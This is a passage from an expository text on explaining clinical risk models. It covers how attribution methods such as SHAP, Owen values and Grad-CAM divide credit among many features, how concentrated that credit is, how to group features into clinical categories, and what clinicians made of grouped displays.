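The effect on a ranking is visible in a model for adults in intensive care from *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues, 2026). The model predicted death within 30 days from 1,587 features: age, sex, and the mean, minimum, maximum, last value and count of each of 317 chart items and laboratory tests over the first six hours. The twelve features with the largest average SHAP values covered only eight measurements, and four of the twelve were from the Glasgow Coma Scale, a bedside score of consciousness. Maximum heart rate ranked 23rd and mean heart rate 31st. Age, which has only one feature, ranked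 first at 0.0192. The three highest coma-scale features together exceed it, at 0.0203, if they do not offset one another.

Splitting credit among overlapping features can also fill a list of top features with repeats. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Warning Model Using an Ensemble Approach* describes a model that predicts cardiac arrest among hospital patients. Its two leading features were the median respiratory rate over 24 hours and over the last six of those hours. Because the two periods overlap, a reader who treats these as separate findings counts some of the same measurements twice.

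Categories and time steps also increase the number of features. *Predictive Attributes for Developing Long COVID*, a study of German primary care records, turned the identity of the patient's practice into several thousand columns. For models that follow patients over time, *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) describes attributions that give a separate number for each combination of time step, feature and output, with no interpretable way to combine them. If such a model runs hourly, a pulse that stays fast all day can appear as 24 small contributions.

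Measurements that carry the same information share credit. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three yes/no features, in which the outcome occurs when A is present together with B or C. The researchers measured how much information each feature supplies about the outcome across a whole population. The Shapley rule gives A an importance of 0.65, and B and C 0.15 each. When the researchers added three exact copies of A, each of its four versions got 0.15, while B and C rose to 0.18 each and ranked first. Similarly, when they made three copies of the top-ranked gene in data on 50 genes from breast cancer patients, the gene that had ranked third moved up to first.

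Catav and colleagues propose crediting each feature with the most it adds to any set of other features. Adding copies of a feature then leaves the ranking unchanged, but the attribution is no longer complete. If all 20 of Hanna's heart-rate features received the full 1.0, their credits would sum to 20, while the difference to be explained is 2.50. The method is meant for scientists who want to know which genes or proteins matter in a disease and who have no score to divide.

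*InstaSHAP* (2025) distinguishes redundancy, where features repeat one another, from synergy, where features have an effect together that they lack separately. The equal split from the three-feature model applies to both, and to groups of any size. If a model adds 0.5 only when five conditions hold at once, each condition gets 0.1. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) developed a series of attributions that report joint effects separately, first for pairs of features and then for larger groups. They applied it to a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that predicted people's income, and found that the forest relied heavily on combinations of many features. An ordinary Shapley attribution would have divided these joint effects among the individual features.

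A model can also combine weak evidence from many features. If 500 yes/no features in Hanna's record each added 0.005 units, they would account for all 2.50 units, and removing one of them would change her 4% risk by about 0.02 percentage points. Weak features often carry overlapping information. Ismukhamedova and colleagues fitted a regression to only the 317 counts of how often staff recorded each item, and it reached an AUROC of 0.790. Yet removing the counts from the full set of features lowered the AUROC by only 0.011, so most of the information they contribute must also be available from the measured values.

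Neural networks often mix their inputs into learned numbers that have no clinical name, so a clinician cannot look one up in the chart, however highly it ranks. The intensive-care study converted radiology reports into 128 such numbers, and the highest-ranked of them came 1,073rd of 1,827 inputs.

Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, avoid part of this problem. Their model reads a patient's history as a sequence of coded events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and tests, and represents each event by a list of learned numbers. They compute integrated gradients for every number and add up the results for each event. The vocabulary has more than 150,000 codes, but the model reads at most 512 events per patient, which limits the number of shares. However, the model combines each laboratory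 test with its result before the calculation begins, so a single share covers both, and a reader cannot tell whether the score moved because the test was ordered or because the result was abnormal.

### Four measures

*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) defines a feature's share as the size of its contribution, ignoring the sign, divided by the total size of all contributions:

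pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σⱼ |φⱼ|

The top-k share is the sum of the k largest shares. With k = 10, it is the proportion of the credit that a ten-line list displays. A cumulative curve plots this sum for every k, and from it a reader can find how many features it takes to reach half the credit. Effective counts compress the whole distribution into one number, and two are in common use:

inverse-square count = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

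entropy count = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If n features share the credit equally and the rest get nothing, both counts equal n.

Suppose a model with 4,000 features gives a child log-odds 3.0 above the baseline, and every contribution is positive. Ten features contribute 0.06 each, or 0.6 together. The other 3,990 contribute the remaining 2.4, or about 0.0006 each. The table compares this child with two others who have the same total.

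| How 3.0 units are divided | Top-ten share | Features needed for half | Inverse-square count | Entropy count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 0.24, the rest about 0.00015 | 80% | 7 | 16 | 55 |
| Ten at 0.06, the rest about 0.0006 | 20% | 1,507 | 240 | 1,990 |
| All 4,000 equal | 0.25% | 2,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

In the middle row, each large feature has a share of 0.02 and each small one a share of about 0.0002. The two counts differ by a factor of eight because they average these shares differently. The inverse-square count is 1 divided by the ordinary average share, with each feature weighted by its own share. That average is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.0002 = 0.00416, so the count is 240. The ten large features contribute 96% of the average. The entropy count averages the logarithms of the shares, and the small features contribute most of the result because they have 80% of the weight. If 40,000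 small features divided the 2.4 units instead of 3,990, the inverse-square count would rise only to 249, while the entropy count would rise to about 12,600.

A list as long as either count would still be inadequate. The 240 largest features hold only 25% of the credit, and the 1,990 largest hold 60%. For a screen with room for ten lines, the top-ten share is the most direct measure, and the cumulative curve shows whether a longer list would help. In the middle row, the curve reaches 20% after ten features and then rises in an almost straight line to the end, so twenty lines would be hardly better than ten.

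The spread also determines whether correcting a few readings could cancel the flag. With the baseline of Hanna's hospital, log-odds of −5.68, this child's score is 6.4%. If the model simply adds up its features' contributions, resetting the ten features with the largest contributions to their baseline values lowers the score to 3.6%, still above a threshold of 2%. Lowering the score below the threshold would require resetting more than 1,000 features.

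Some researchers define concentration by this kind of experiment. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes effective complexity, the smallest number of important features that must keep their values for the model's loss to stay within a set tolerance. Entropy is convenient to compute, but according to the same review it may not match what people find complex. For example, a nurse might find five unfamiliar ratios harder to read than fifteen vital signs.

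Another common measure is the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when all features have equal shares of the credit and approaches 1 when a single feature has all of it. In the middle row it is 0.20. If developers added another 4,000 features that the model never used, the index would rise to 0.60, while the feature contributions for the child and both effective counts would stay the same. This makes the index a poor way to compare models with different numbers of features. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, applies the Gini index and a normalised entropy to groups of features instead of single features.

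A low concentration score doesn't mean an explanation is inaccurate. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, points out that the Gini index penalises an accurate explanation when the relevant evidence is spread evenly across the image. Similarly, if a model relies on 2,000 features, an attribution that names only five is wrong, even though it is more concentrated.

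### Contributions that cancel

The example above had only positive contributions, but real attributions have both signs. Suppose the features that raise a child's score add up to +9.0 and those that lower it add up to −6.0. The net difference is again 3.0, but the contributions total 15.0 units ignoring sign. The ten largest are +0.15 each, or 1.5 together. A chart might show these ten bars and one more for "all other features, +1.5", making the ten appear to explain half the net difference. The last bar combines +7.5 and −6.0, so the ten features account for a tenth of the 15.0 units.

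Dividing by the net score can even produce shares above 100%. If the ten largest features had contributed +0.4 each, they would have accounted for 133% of the net score. The formula for shares therefore ignores signs. A display that reports a top-ten share should also give the positive and negative totals, because the share alone does not show how much they cancel.

Correlated features are one source of cancellation. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) notes that SHAP sometimes gives one of two correlated features a positive value and the other a negative one, which makes the list of top features hard to trust. For example, a regression might add 0.03 for each beat per minute in a child's latest heart rate and subtract 0.02 for each beat in the highest, because a pulse that has come down from its peak is reassuring. A child whose latest and highest readings are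 both 40 beats above the baseline then gets +1.2 for the latest and −0.8 for the highest. The chart makes a high maximum pulse look reassuring, but the model has added a net 0.4 for a pulse that is fast and has not come down.

Effects can also cancel within a single feature's share. Suppose a fast heart rate adds 0.5 when combined with fever but subtracts 0.5 when combined with a recent painful procedure. For a child with all three, heart rate's half of each effect is +0.25 and −0.25, which sum to zero. Heart rate then disappears from the chart even though the model used it in both combinations. The separate joint effects that Bordt and von Luxburg compute would show both uses, but the explanation would be longer.

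### How concentrated published models are

Models with few inputs give the most readable attributions. *HepDecide*, a prototype for patients with chronic liver disease, has three models that use routine blood tests and a few personal characteristics. The five leading features hold 57.9% of the average attribution in the model for steatohepatitis (an inflamed fatty liver), 72.6% in the one for cirrhosis, and 69.0% in the one for survival with liver cancer. How much concentration these percentages show depends on the number of inputs. In a model with ten equally important inputs, any five would hold half the credit.

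In the intensive-care model with 1,587 features, the average SHAP values of the top six features, including age, add up to 0.051. In a related version that also read heart tracings and radiology reports, the values for the same structured data totalled 0.66. Comparing the two versions gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests that age accounts for about 3% of the total and the top six features for about 8%. These figures are also averages over 2,000 patients, which can exaggerate the spread. If a different feature dominated each patient's score, each patient's explanation would be short, but the average would still look widely spread. A hospital that wants to know whether its explanations fit on a screen has to compute the top ten features' share of the total for each flagged child and look at how that share varies.

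A few inputs do dominate in some large models. Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, trained a language model on 467 discharge summaries of adults with kidney stones to predict whether a stay had been longer than the median. They used LIME to rank the words in 20 summaries and deleted the top ten one at a time. The model's confidence typically fell sharply after the first one or two deletions and changed little after the third or fourth. Random deletions had a weaker, more gradual effect. The summaries were hundreds of words long, so the number of inputs alone does not determine how widely the credit is spread. LIME still gave noticeable scores to words lower on the list, so the explanation looked more diffuse than the model's behaviour was.

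An early model with 13,654 features produced both patterns. *Improving Palliative Care with Deep Learning* (Avati, Jung and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network trained to find patients likely to die within 3 to 12 months, so that a palliative care team could approach them. The records came from an adult and a children's hospital at Stanford, and the patients who died tended to be older. Most of the features were counts of diagnosis, procedure and prescription codes in four periods of the past year. On average, only 74 features were non-zero for a given patient.

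To explain a prediction, the researchers deleted every occurrence of one code from the record, rebuilt the features and measured how far the probability fell. They tested only codes that the patient had, which cut the candidates from thousands to a few dozen. They had considered adding absent codes too, but the results were irrelevant. Adding a brain cancer code to the record of somebody without brain cancer raises the predicted risk a great deal, but this doesn't help explain that patient's prediction. Deleting a code from all four periods at once also prevented the credit from being split among its separate counts.

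The paper prints two randomly chosen explanations. One is for an 81-year-old with a history of bladder and prostate cancer, whom the model correctly gave a probability of 94.6%. Removing the most influential code, for the bladder cancer, lowered this by only half a percentage point. The effects of all 15 listed factors add up to 1.9 points. The other patient had rectal cancer that had spread to the liver, and the model gave a probability of 90.9%, but the patient survived the year. Removing the record of 19 scans lowered that probability by 22 points, and removing either cancer code lowered it by about 13.

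The contrast persists on the log-odds scale, where the largest effects are 0.10 for the first patient and 1.52 for the second, so the difficulty of moving probabilities near 100% does not explain it. The first patient's record included 60 days in hospital and 21 scans, so plenty of evidence of serious illness remained after any single deletion. The score may have rested on many weak clues, or on strong ones that duplicated each other. Removing codes one at a time cannot distinguish these possibilities, but removing all the cancer codes together would have helped. The flag with the short, convincing explanation was the wrong one, which shows that concentrated credit does not guarantee a correct flag, although two patients cannot establish a pattern.

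### Telling the sources of spread apart

The choice of features alone can change every measure above. In the 4,000-feature example, replacing each of the ten large features with four near-copies that divide its credit lowers the top-ten share from 20% to 5% and raises the inverse-square count from 240 to about 860, though every child's score stays the same. Developers can check for this by adding up the contributions of all features derived from the same original measurement, as *Use of Machine Learning to Develop and Evaluate Models* did for surgical patients. If a few measurements then hold most of the credit, the feature set caused the spread.

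Adding up the SHAP values of related features does not show what a model with fewer features would have done. *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers generated outcomes from a known formula, trained a network, then added two redundant and two irrelevant features and trained it again. The redundant features changed the SHAP values substantially, and summing the values of related features did not restore the original ones. The retrained network had learned to use its inputs differently, so the sums describe it correctly but do not describe the original network.

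An attribution method can spread credit across several features even when the model uses only one of them. Suppose a record contains 20 identical copies of the heart rate and the model uses only one, which adds 1.0 to its output. Interventional SHAP gives that copy 1.0 and the others zero. Conditional SHAP gives each copy 0.05, because any of them reveals the value of the one the model uses. *Feature Importance* (2023) describes a similar contrast across a population. A measure based on dropping features gives zero to a feature that has a perfect duplicate, while the Shapley value can be large even for a feature with no functional relationship to the outcome. Comparing methods on the same model and the same child shows whether the choice of method affects the spread.

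Estimation error can make credit look more widely spread than it is. If sampling leaves a random error with a standard deviation of 0.003 in each of 4,000 contributions, the absolute values of the errors alone add up to about 9.6 units, three times the real total in the example. The ten features at 0.06 would still stand out, but their apparent share would fall from 20% to roughly 6%. In the intensive-care study, the sum of an individual patient's attributions differed from the correct total by about a third on average, and quadrupling the number of samples halved the error. A developer who finds a very diffuse attribution should therefore rerun it with more samples before drawing conclusions.

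If the credit is still spread out after these checks, the spread comes from the model, and developers have some control over it. Many regressions include a penalty on squared weights to keep the weights small. Under this penalty, a weight of 1 on one feature adds 1, while weights of 0.05 on 20 identical features add only 0.05 in total, so training tends towards the even split. A penalty on absolute weights is 1 in both cases, and it tends to leave many features out. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) applies the Gini index to networks trained in different ways. Its hypothesis is that training on deliberately misleading inputs gives more concentrated attributions than a penalty on absolute weights does, at similar accuracy. Retraining can also reorder a list of features without changing accuracy, so developers should compare more than one trained version.

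## Grouping features into clinical categories

Adding up the contributions of related features can shorten an attribution without changing the model. Hanna's fast heart rate missed the top ten when its contribution of 1.0 unit was split across 20 features. A single line for heart rate would come first, and the nurse would know which reading to repeat. How well this works depends on which features the developer groups and how the software computes the total.

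### Choosing the groups

Grouping by original measurement requires the least judgement, because the software that created the features records where each one came from. The latest heart rate, the maximum and the slope all go under heart rate. However, the 72 variables behind the Philadelphia deterioration model would still make 72 groups, too many to read beside an alert.

Grouping by organ system gives a shorter list, perhaps eight categories such as breathing and circulation, but many features fit more than one. Lactate could go under circulation or metabolism, and an inhaled bronchodilator under breathing or treatment. A developer can also group features by time window, such as the last hour, the rest of the visit and everything before it. This shows how much of the score comes from recent events. Grouping by data source separates vital signs, laboratory results and written notes, which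 helps anyone who suspects one source is faulty.

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, distinguish grouping features by practical meaning from grouping them by statistical dependence, in which a clustering algorithm puts correlated features together. Clustering keeps features that share attribution in the same group, but the group may have no clinical name. Jullum et al. acknowledge there is no gold standard for grouping features and suggest explaining the same prediction with several groupings.

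### Summing features or treating a group as one player

The simplest group total is the sum of the individual Shapley values. The alternative is to treat each group as a single player, switching all its features from baseline values to the child's values at once. For this, Jullum and colleagues give the ordinary Shapley formula, except that n is now the number of groups and S is a set of groups.

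In the three-feature model, fever and heart rate can form one group, with slow refill on its own. Their individual values were 0.75 for fever and 1.00 for heart rate, a sum of 1.75. With the pair treated as one player, there are two possible orders. The pair adds 1.5 if it comes first. If it comes after slow refill, it raises the total from 1.0 to 3.0, adding 2.0. The average is again 1.75.

If the model adds a further 0.6 when all three signs are present, the total rises to 3.6. The Shapley rule gives each sign a third of the extra, so fever rises to 0.95, heart rate to 1.20 and their sum to 2.15. Treated as one player, the pair still adds 1.5 if it comes before slow refill but now adds 2.6 if it comes after, for an average of 2.05. The pair gets two-thirds of the 0.6 when its features are scored separately and summed, because it has two of the three features, but only half when it is scored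 as one of two groups.

Summing the features' attributions and calculating one attribution for the whole group can give very different results when one measurement has many features. If an effect appears only when nine heart-rate features and one temperature feature all take the child's values, summing gives heart rate 90% of the credit and the group calculation gives it 50%. The summed total therefore depends partly on how many features the developer derived from each measurement.

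With interventional filling, effects that involve only one or two features never make the two calculations differ. With conditional filling, correlation between groups can make them differ even in a linear model, because a feature gets credit for the information it carries about features in other groups. Jullum and colleagues found this in simulations with ten features. They also report a large difference for a non-linear model with independent features. All the joint effects in that model involve only two features, so in theory the two calculations should agree. The reported difference is probably due to random error in the estimates.

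Yes/no features that come from a single category should be switched together. Suppose the model stores Hanna's triage category as five markers, exactly one of which equals 1. If the software switches these markers one at a time, it will score children who are in two triage categories or in none. Heart-rate features should also be switched together, with all the replacement values taken from the same past patient. Otherwise, the software may score a child whose latest heart rate is above her highest, which is impossible.

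Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, showed that the sum of the markers' values generally differs from the value of the category as a whole. In their simulated example, changing the coding scheme changed the sign of the sum and the values of other variables. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls adding up the markers' values a "common misconception". Many published totals are sums of this kind, and they are safe only when joint effects and correlations across groups are small.

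Treating groups as players also makes exact calculation practical, because twelve groups have only 4,096 subsets. If the software fills in absent groups from 200 past patients, it runs the model at most 819,200 times for one child.

### The nested calculation

The Owen value divides credit between groups and then among the features within each group, for which the group calculation gives no figures. It averages a feature's contributions over only those orders in which the members of each group are added consecutively. In the three-feature model with the extra 0.6, four of the six orders meet this condition. Fever adds 0.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 1.6 in these orders, an average of 0.90, and heart rate adds an average of 1.15.

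| Calculation | Fever | Heart rate | Fever and heart rate together | Slow refill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of Shapley values | 0.95 | 1.20 | 2.15 | 1.45 |
| Group as one player | none | none | 2.05 | 1.55 |
| Owen value | 0.90 | 1.15 | 2.05 | 1.55 |

*Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) explains that the Owen values in a group add up to the group's Shapley value. A screen can therefore show a total for breathing and let the nurse open it to see the parts that add up to it. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) extends the calculation to several levels, with pixels inside regions of an image. A clinical version could put features inside measurements and measurements inside organ systems.

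A drawback of grouping is that features with identical roles in the model can get different credit. Slow refill gets 0.30 of the extra 0.6, while fever and heart rate get 0.15 each, although all three are equally necessary for the effect. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) proves that the Owen value lacks the equal-treatment guarantee of ordinary Shapley values.

Developers can compute Owen values with PartitionExplainer, a tool in the SHAP library. According to the library's documentation, the time an exact calculation takes grows with the square of the number of features if the hierarchy is balanced. By default, the tool uses the clustering that comes with the data-masking component, so a developer who wants clinical categories has to supply them.

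### The same flag under two groupings

For example, a child on a ward might score 2.0 units above the baseline in a model that adds up its features' contributions. Measured breathing rates and oxygen levels contribute 0.4, and the number of times nurses recorded the breathing rate contributes 0.5. Heart rates and blood pressures contribute 0.5, and the number of heart-rate readings contributes 0.2. Everything else contributes 0.4. The developer can group each count with its measurement or give the counts their own category.

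| Category | Counts placed with their measurement | Counts placed separately |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Circulation | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Frequent checks by nurses | none | 0.7 |
| Everything else | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A doctor who sees the first version will probably examine the child's chest, while one who sees the second will ask why the nurses were checking so often. Both versions are arithmetically correct for the same model and the same child. The separate category is more informative here because it does not present the nurses' behaviour as a finding about the child's lungs.

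When the model contains joint effects, moving one feature to a different group can change another feature's credit. In the three-feature model with the extra 0.6, fever has an Owen value of 0.90 when it shares a group with the heart rate. Moving the heart rate into a circulation group with slow refill raises fever's value to 1.05. Naudot and colleagues therefore warn against comparing scores from different groupings. In a credit-risk example from *Why Groups Matter* (2024), Owen values gave much more weight to a group of features about overdue payments than integrated gradients or an ungrouped Shapley method did.

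### What a group total loses

A category's total can hide opposite effects. If a high lactate contributes +0.9 and a normal white cell count contributes −0.8, a line reading "laboratory tests, +0.1" would suggest that the blood results hardly mattered, and the doctor could miss the lactate. Cancellation within a single measurement is less of a problem. In the earlier regression, the latest and highest heart rates had opposite signs, and their net +0.4 is easier to understand than either number alone. A broad category should therefore show its positive and negative totals separately, while a single measurement can usually show just the net figure.

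A group's total also does not identify which of its features mattered. Jullum and colleagues apply their method to car insurance, with 13 features in a group called personal information. This group raised one driver's predicted risk of a claim the most, and they find that unsurprising because she has a long commute and two children who drive. That explanation is plausible, but the group's value would be the same if her income or job category had produced the increase. Naudot and colleagues note that a group can score highly because several features matter individually or because they have a strong effect together.

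Categories with more features also tend to have larger total attributions. If all 3,000 of a model's features contributed equally and 1,500 of them came from laboratory tests, a laboratory category would receive half the total attribution. The attribution would look concentrated, but the nurse would have nothing specific to check.

### What paediatric clinicians made of grouped features

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021) designed the grouped display in *VBridge* with six clinicians at the Children's Hospital of Zhejiang University School of Medicine, two from cardiac intensive care and four from cardiology. The models predicted complications after heart surgery and were built from the records of 1,826 patients in a database of children aged 0 to 18. Of these patients, 456 had complications. All six clinicians found it hard to explore hundreds of features and wanted related ones grouped together.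 VBridge groups features by the series of readings they came from and by whether they date from before or during surgery. It sums the SHAP values in each group, and users can open a group to see its members.

One of the cardiologists used VBridge to examine a two-month-old with a high predicted risk of cardiac complications. The bar for features from the operation was much longer than the bar for earlier features. He opened it and found the length of the surgery and the time on a heart-lung machine at the top. He then looked at lactate and oxygen saturation, where most of the credit went to the averages. He couldn't see from an average when the lactate had risen, so he opened the original readings. The lactate was normal at the start and began to climb after two o'clock. The pulse dropped suddenly at about half past two, and he thought an emergency at that moment was the likely cause. The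 periods that VBridge highlighted as influential mostly covered the time on the heart-lung machine, not this drop. He found the right records through the group total, but he reached the clinical explanation by reading them himself.

A senior doctor expected no complications in an 11-month-old whom the model had placed at high risk of lung problems. The display showed high contributions from carboxyhaemoglobin, a blood measurement she had never used for this purpose, and from a sign of possible anaemia that she had overlooked. She came to agree with the model. Without the child's outcome, nobody can tell whether she corrected an oversight or accepted a wrong flag. Four clinicians praised the hierarchy in interviews, but Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether the display made the clinicians' decisions more accurate.

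*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) draws on the same project and its six clinicians, along with work in four other fields. It reports that some aggregated features, such as an average or a trend, were harder to interpret than the original signal. This finding concerns the features themselves, so it is not evidence against grouping them. The clinicians wanted related features together and also wanted to see the readings behind an average.

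The paper proposes a list of properties that make a feature useful to people who are not data scientists. The examples here apply the list to a child in an emergency department.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Uses words and codes that staff know | "Heart rate", not "x12" |
| Human-worded | Uses the phrasing staff would use | "Triage category: 3", not "triage category is 3: true" |
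| Understandable | Refers to a real quantity that staff can reason about | Heart rate, not its logarithm |
| Meaningful | Staff have reason to connect it with the outcome | Heart rate, perhaps not zip code |
| Abstract concept | Combines several inputs by a formula, usually one that experts chose | A coma score |
| Trackable | Leads back to the raw data | An average shown with its readings |
| Simulatable | Staff could recompute it | "Latest minus first heart rate", not "heart rate trend" |

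A line such as "breathing, +0.9" can be readable and meaningful, but it shows only the category's contribution. The breathing category has no value that staff can compare with a normal range, as they can with an abstract concept such as a coma score. A nurse can judge it only by opening it and looking at the measurements inside.

Paediatric clinicians in another study also preferred grouped features. In *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020) showed prototype displays to 21 critical care nurses and doctors at a children's hospital in Pittsburgh. The displays explained a model that predicted death in hospital from 146 features. All participants preferred combined information, such as one bar for everything derived from blood pressure. The final design shows groups, and pointing at a group reveals its individual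 features. Like the Zhejiang interviews, these sessions recorded preferences but did not test how the displays affected decisions.

### Dividing credit between data sources first

Some models combine very different kinds of data, such as clinical notes and vital signs, so it makes sense to ask which source mattered before asking which feature did. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) calls the first step modality attribution and recommends doing it before looking at individual features. The clinician then looks for the influential phrases if the notes dominated, or the influential measurements and hours if the vital signs did.

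*Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith, 2025) describes such a system, built on MIMIC-III, a database of mostly adult intensive-care patients. One neural network uses 48 hours of vital signs and related measurements to estimate the risk of death, and another uses the clinical notes. The system converts both estimates to log-odds, rescales them, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds the results. It then computes each source's share from these weighted contributions, using the same formula as for a feature's share.

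The last step is a simple sum, so no Shapley calculation is necessary at this level. On 2,448 test stays, the combined model had an AUROC of 0.891, compared with 0.876 for notes alone and 0.855 for vital signs alone. The median share for notes was about 37%.

The formula for shares ignores signs, so the shares do not show whether a source raised or lowered the risk. If notes contribute +1.2 and vital signs −0.8, the shares are 60% and 40%, as they would be if both raised the risk. The sources pointed in opposite directions in 16.1% of stays. Of these patients, 28% died, compared with 4% when both sources indicated low risk and 67% when both indicated high risk. The system therefore also reports each source's own estimate and labels conflicts, which is more useful to a clinician than the share.

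Attribution by source shows where the model found its evidence, but not necessarily what the evidence was about. If a nurse writes that a patient is breathing fast, any credit for that phrase goes to the notes, even if the monitor also recorded the fast breathing. The evaluation used past records from a single hospital, and the paper reports no test with clinicians.

### Judging a grouping

A hospital should choose its feature groups before anyone sees the case. Ten measurements can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and someone who tries several after seeing a flag can probably find one that gives a convincing explanation. Some users will still want to make their own groups. Participants in *Explainable recommendation* suggested allowing this alongside default categories such as patient history and laboratory tests. Software can do so if it keeps the default grouping visible and recalculates the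 totals.

The categories should also be familiar to clinicians. Naudot and colleagues advise treating features as a unit only when they form one in practice, not just because software can combine them. One of the Zhejiang doctors suggested borrowing categories from the forms clinicians use to communicate with each other. A developer can test a proposed list by asking several nurses and doctors to sort the same features independently. If they disagree about where a count of breathing-rate readings belongs, the count probably needs its own category.

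Finally, the display should show what the named categories leave out. If five categories account for 1.6 of Hanna's 2.50 units, a last line should give the other 0.9, the number of features behind it, and its positive and negative parts, such as +2.1 and −1.2.

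## Highlighting words in notes and regions in images

A display can list vital signs and laboratory tests by name, but clinical notes and X-rays are harder to divide into meaningful parts. A radiograph of 320 by 320 pixels gives a model 102,400 inputs, and no single pixel means anything to a doctor. Explanation software therefore usually produces a saliency map, which shades the original note or image so that the words or regions that mattered more are brighter. What "mattered more" means depends on how the software computed the shading. A saliency map can make attribution readable when it is spread over many pixels, because people can see a bright patch even if each pixel in it has only a tiny share.

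### How software makes the map

The simplest map uses gradients. The software computes ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score f changes when pixel xᵢ changes slightly, and ignores its sign. The larger the result, the brighter the pixel on the map. Slightly changing a bright pixel would move the score a lot, up or down, but that pixel may not have raised the score at all. The map can also miss strong evidence, as the gradient at a single point did for the fever of 38.9 °C. A part of a lung that is already very white on the X-ray may come out dark on the map because making it slightly whiter would barely change the score. For text, a model represents each word by a list of learned numbers, and the software combines their gradients into one value per word.

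Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) starts from a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. In a convolutional network, which scans an image for patterns, this layer consists of coarse grids called channels. Each channel records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM weights every channel by the average gradient of the score with respect to it, adds the weighted grids and sets negative results to zero:

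L(u, v) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(u, v))

Here Aₖ(u, v) is the value of channel k at position (u, v), and αₖ is that channel's average gradient. Suppose a tiny network has two channels with four positions each. It averages each channel, multiplies the first average by 2 and the second by −1, and adds the results to get its score.

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | 2 × channel 1 − channel 2 | Shown on the map |
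|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Upper right | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Lower left | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Lower right | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Both channels average 1, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1. The fourth column sums to 4, which is the score multiplied by the number of positions. The upper right added 6/4 = 1.5 to the score, and the two positions on the left each subtracted 0.25. The true gradients are the weights divided by four, which leaves the pattern of shading unchanged. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, point out that the same relationship holds for any network that ends in such an average and a weighted sum. Before the software removes the negative values, the map is an exact breakdown of the score by position, apart from a constant. In these networks, a bright region is where the patterns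 the network found raised the score most.

The finished map does not show the regions that lowered the score. The software usually stretches the colours to fit each image, so weak evidence can look as vivid as strong evidence. The map is also coarser than it appears. In the convolutional network that Chapagai and colleagues trained, each of the 1,024 channels has only 10 by 10 positions, so each position covers a square 32 pixels wide. The software then smooths the result to full size.

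Transformers, the networks behind most language models and many recent image models, often lack this final average. Developers adapt Grad-CAM to them in different ways, so two maps called Grad-CAM can come from different calculations. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network* (2025) takes the activations and gradients from the last processing block, while Chapagai and colleagues take them from an earlier step in the same block.

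Transformers also have attention weights, which can easily be used to shade the words in a text. To process a word, a transformer gives every word in the text a positive weight, with all the weights summing to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information it holds about them. A large weight only means that the word had a large part in that average. In a much simplified model with one round of attention, a phrase's contribution is its weight multiplied by a value that the model has learned for it.

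| Phrase in the note | Attention weight | Learned value | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mother at bedside" | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| "playing with toys" | 0.3 | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| "grunting" | 0.2 | +3.0 | +0.6 |

The brightest phrase contributed nothing, the next brightest lowered the score, and the faintest was the only one that raised it. Because the weights always sum to 1, something will be bright even in a healthy child's notes. Real transformers have many rounds of attention, and after the first few, the information stored at one word includes much from its neighbours. Jain and Wallace disputed in 2019 that attention weights explain predictions, and *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo et al., 2025) describes the debate as still open. In the intensive-care test by Hardt and colleagues, choosing results by attention weight identified worrying ones only slightly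 more often than choosing at random.

### A location is not a reason

In the Grad-CAM example, channel 1 alone produced the 6 in the upper right. The map would look the same if a hundred other channels had produced that 6, because adding up the channels discards which pattern the network found. A map can therefore highlight a child's right lung without showing whether the network responded to a white patch, a collapsed lobe or a monitor wire across the chest. A doctor who already suspects pneumonia will probably interpret the highlight as a sign of pneumonia.

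*GreenRFM* (2026), a paper on a radiology model, shows Grad-CAM maps for CT and MRI scans. In patients with an enlarged spleen, the maps often highlighted the liver as well. The paper suggests that the model may compare the sizes of the two organs, or may have learned that they are often enlarged together. Comparing their sizes would be a sensible way to judge a spleen, but relying on the association could produce a wrong flag in a patient whose liver alone is large. The map is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them would take an experiment, such as changing the size of the liver in the image and rescoring it.

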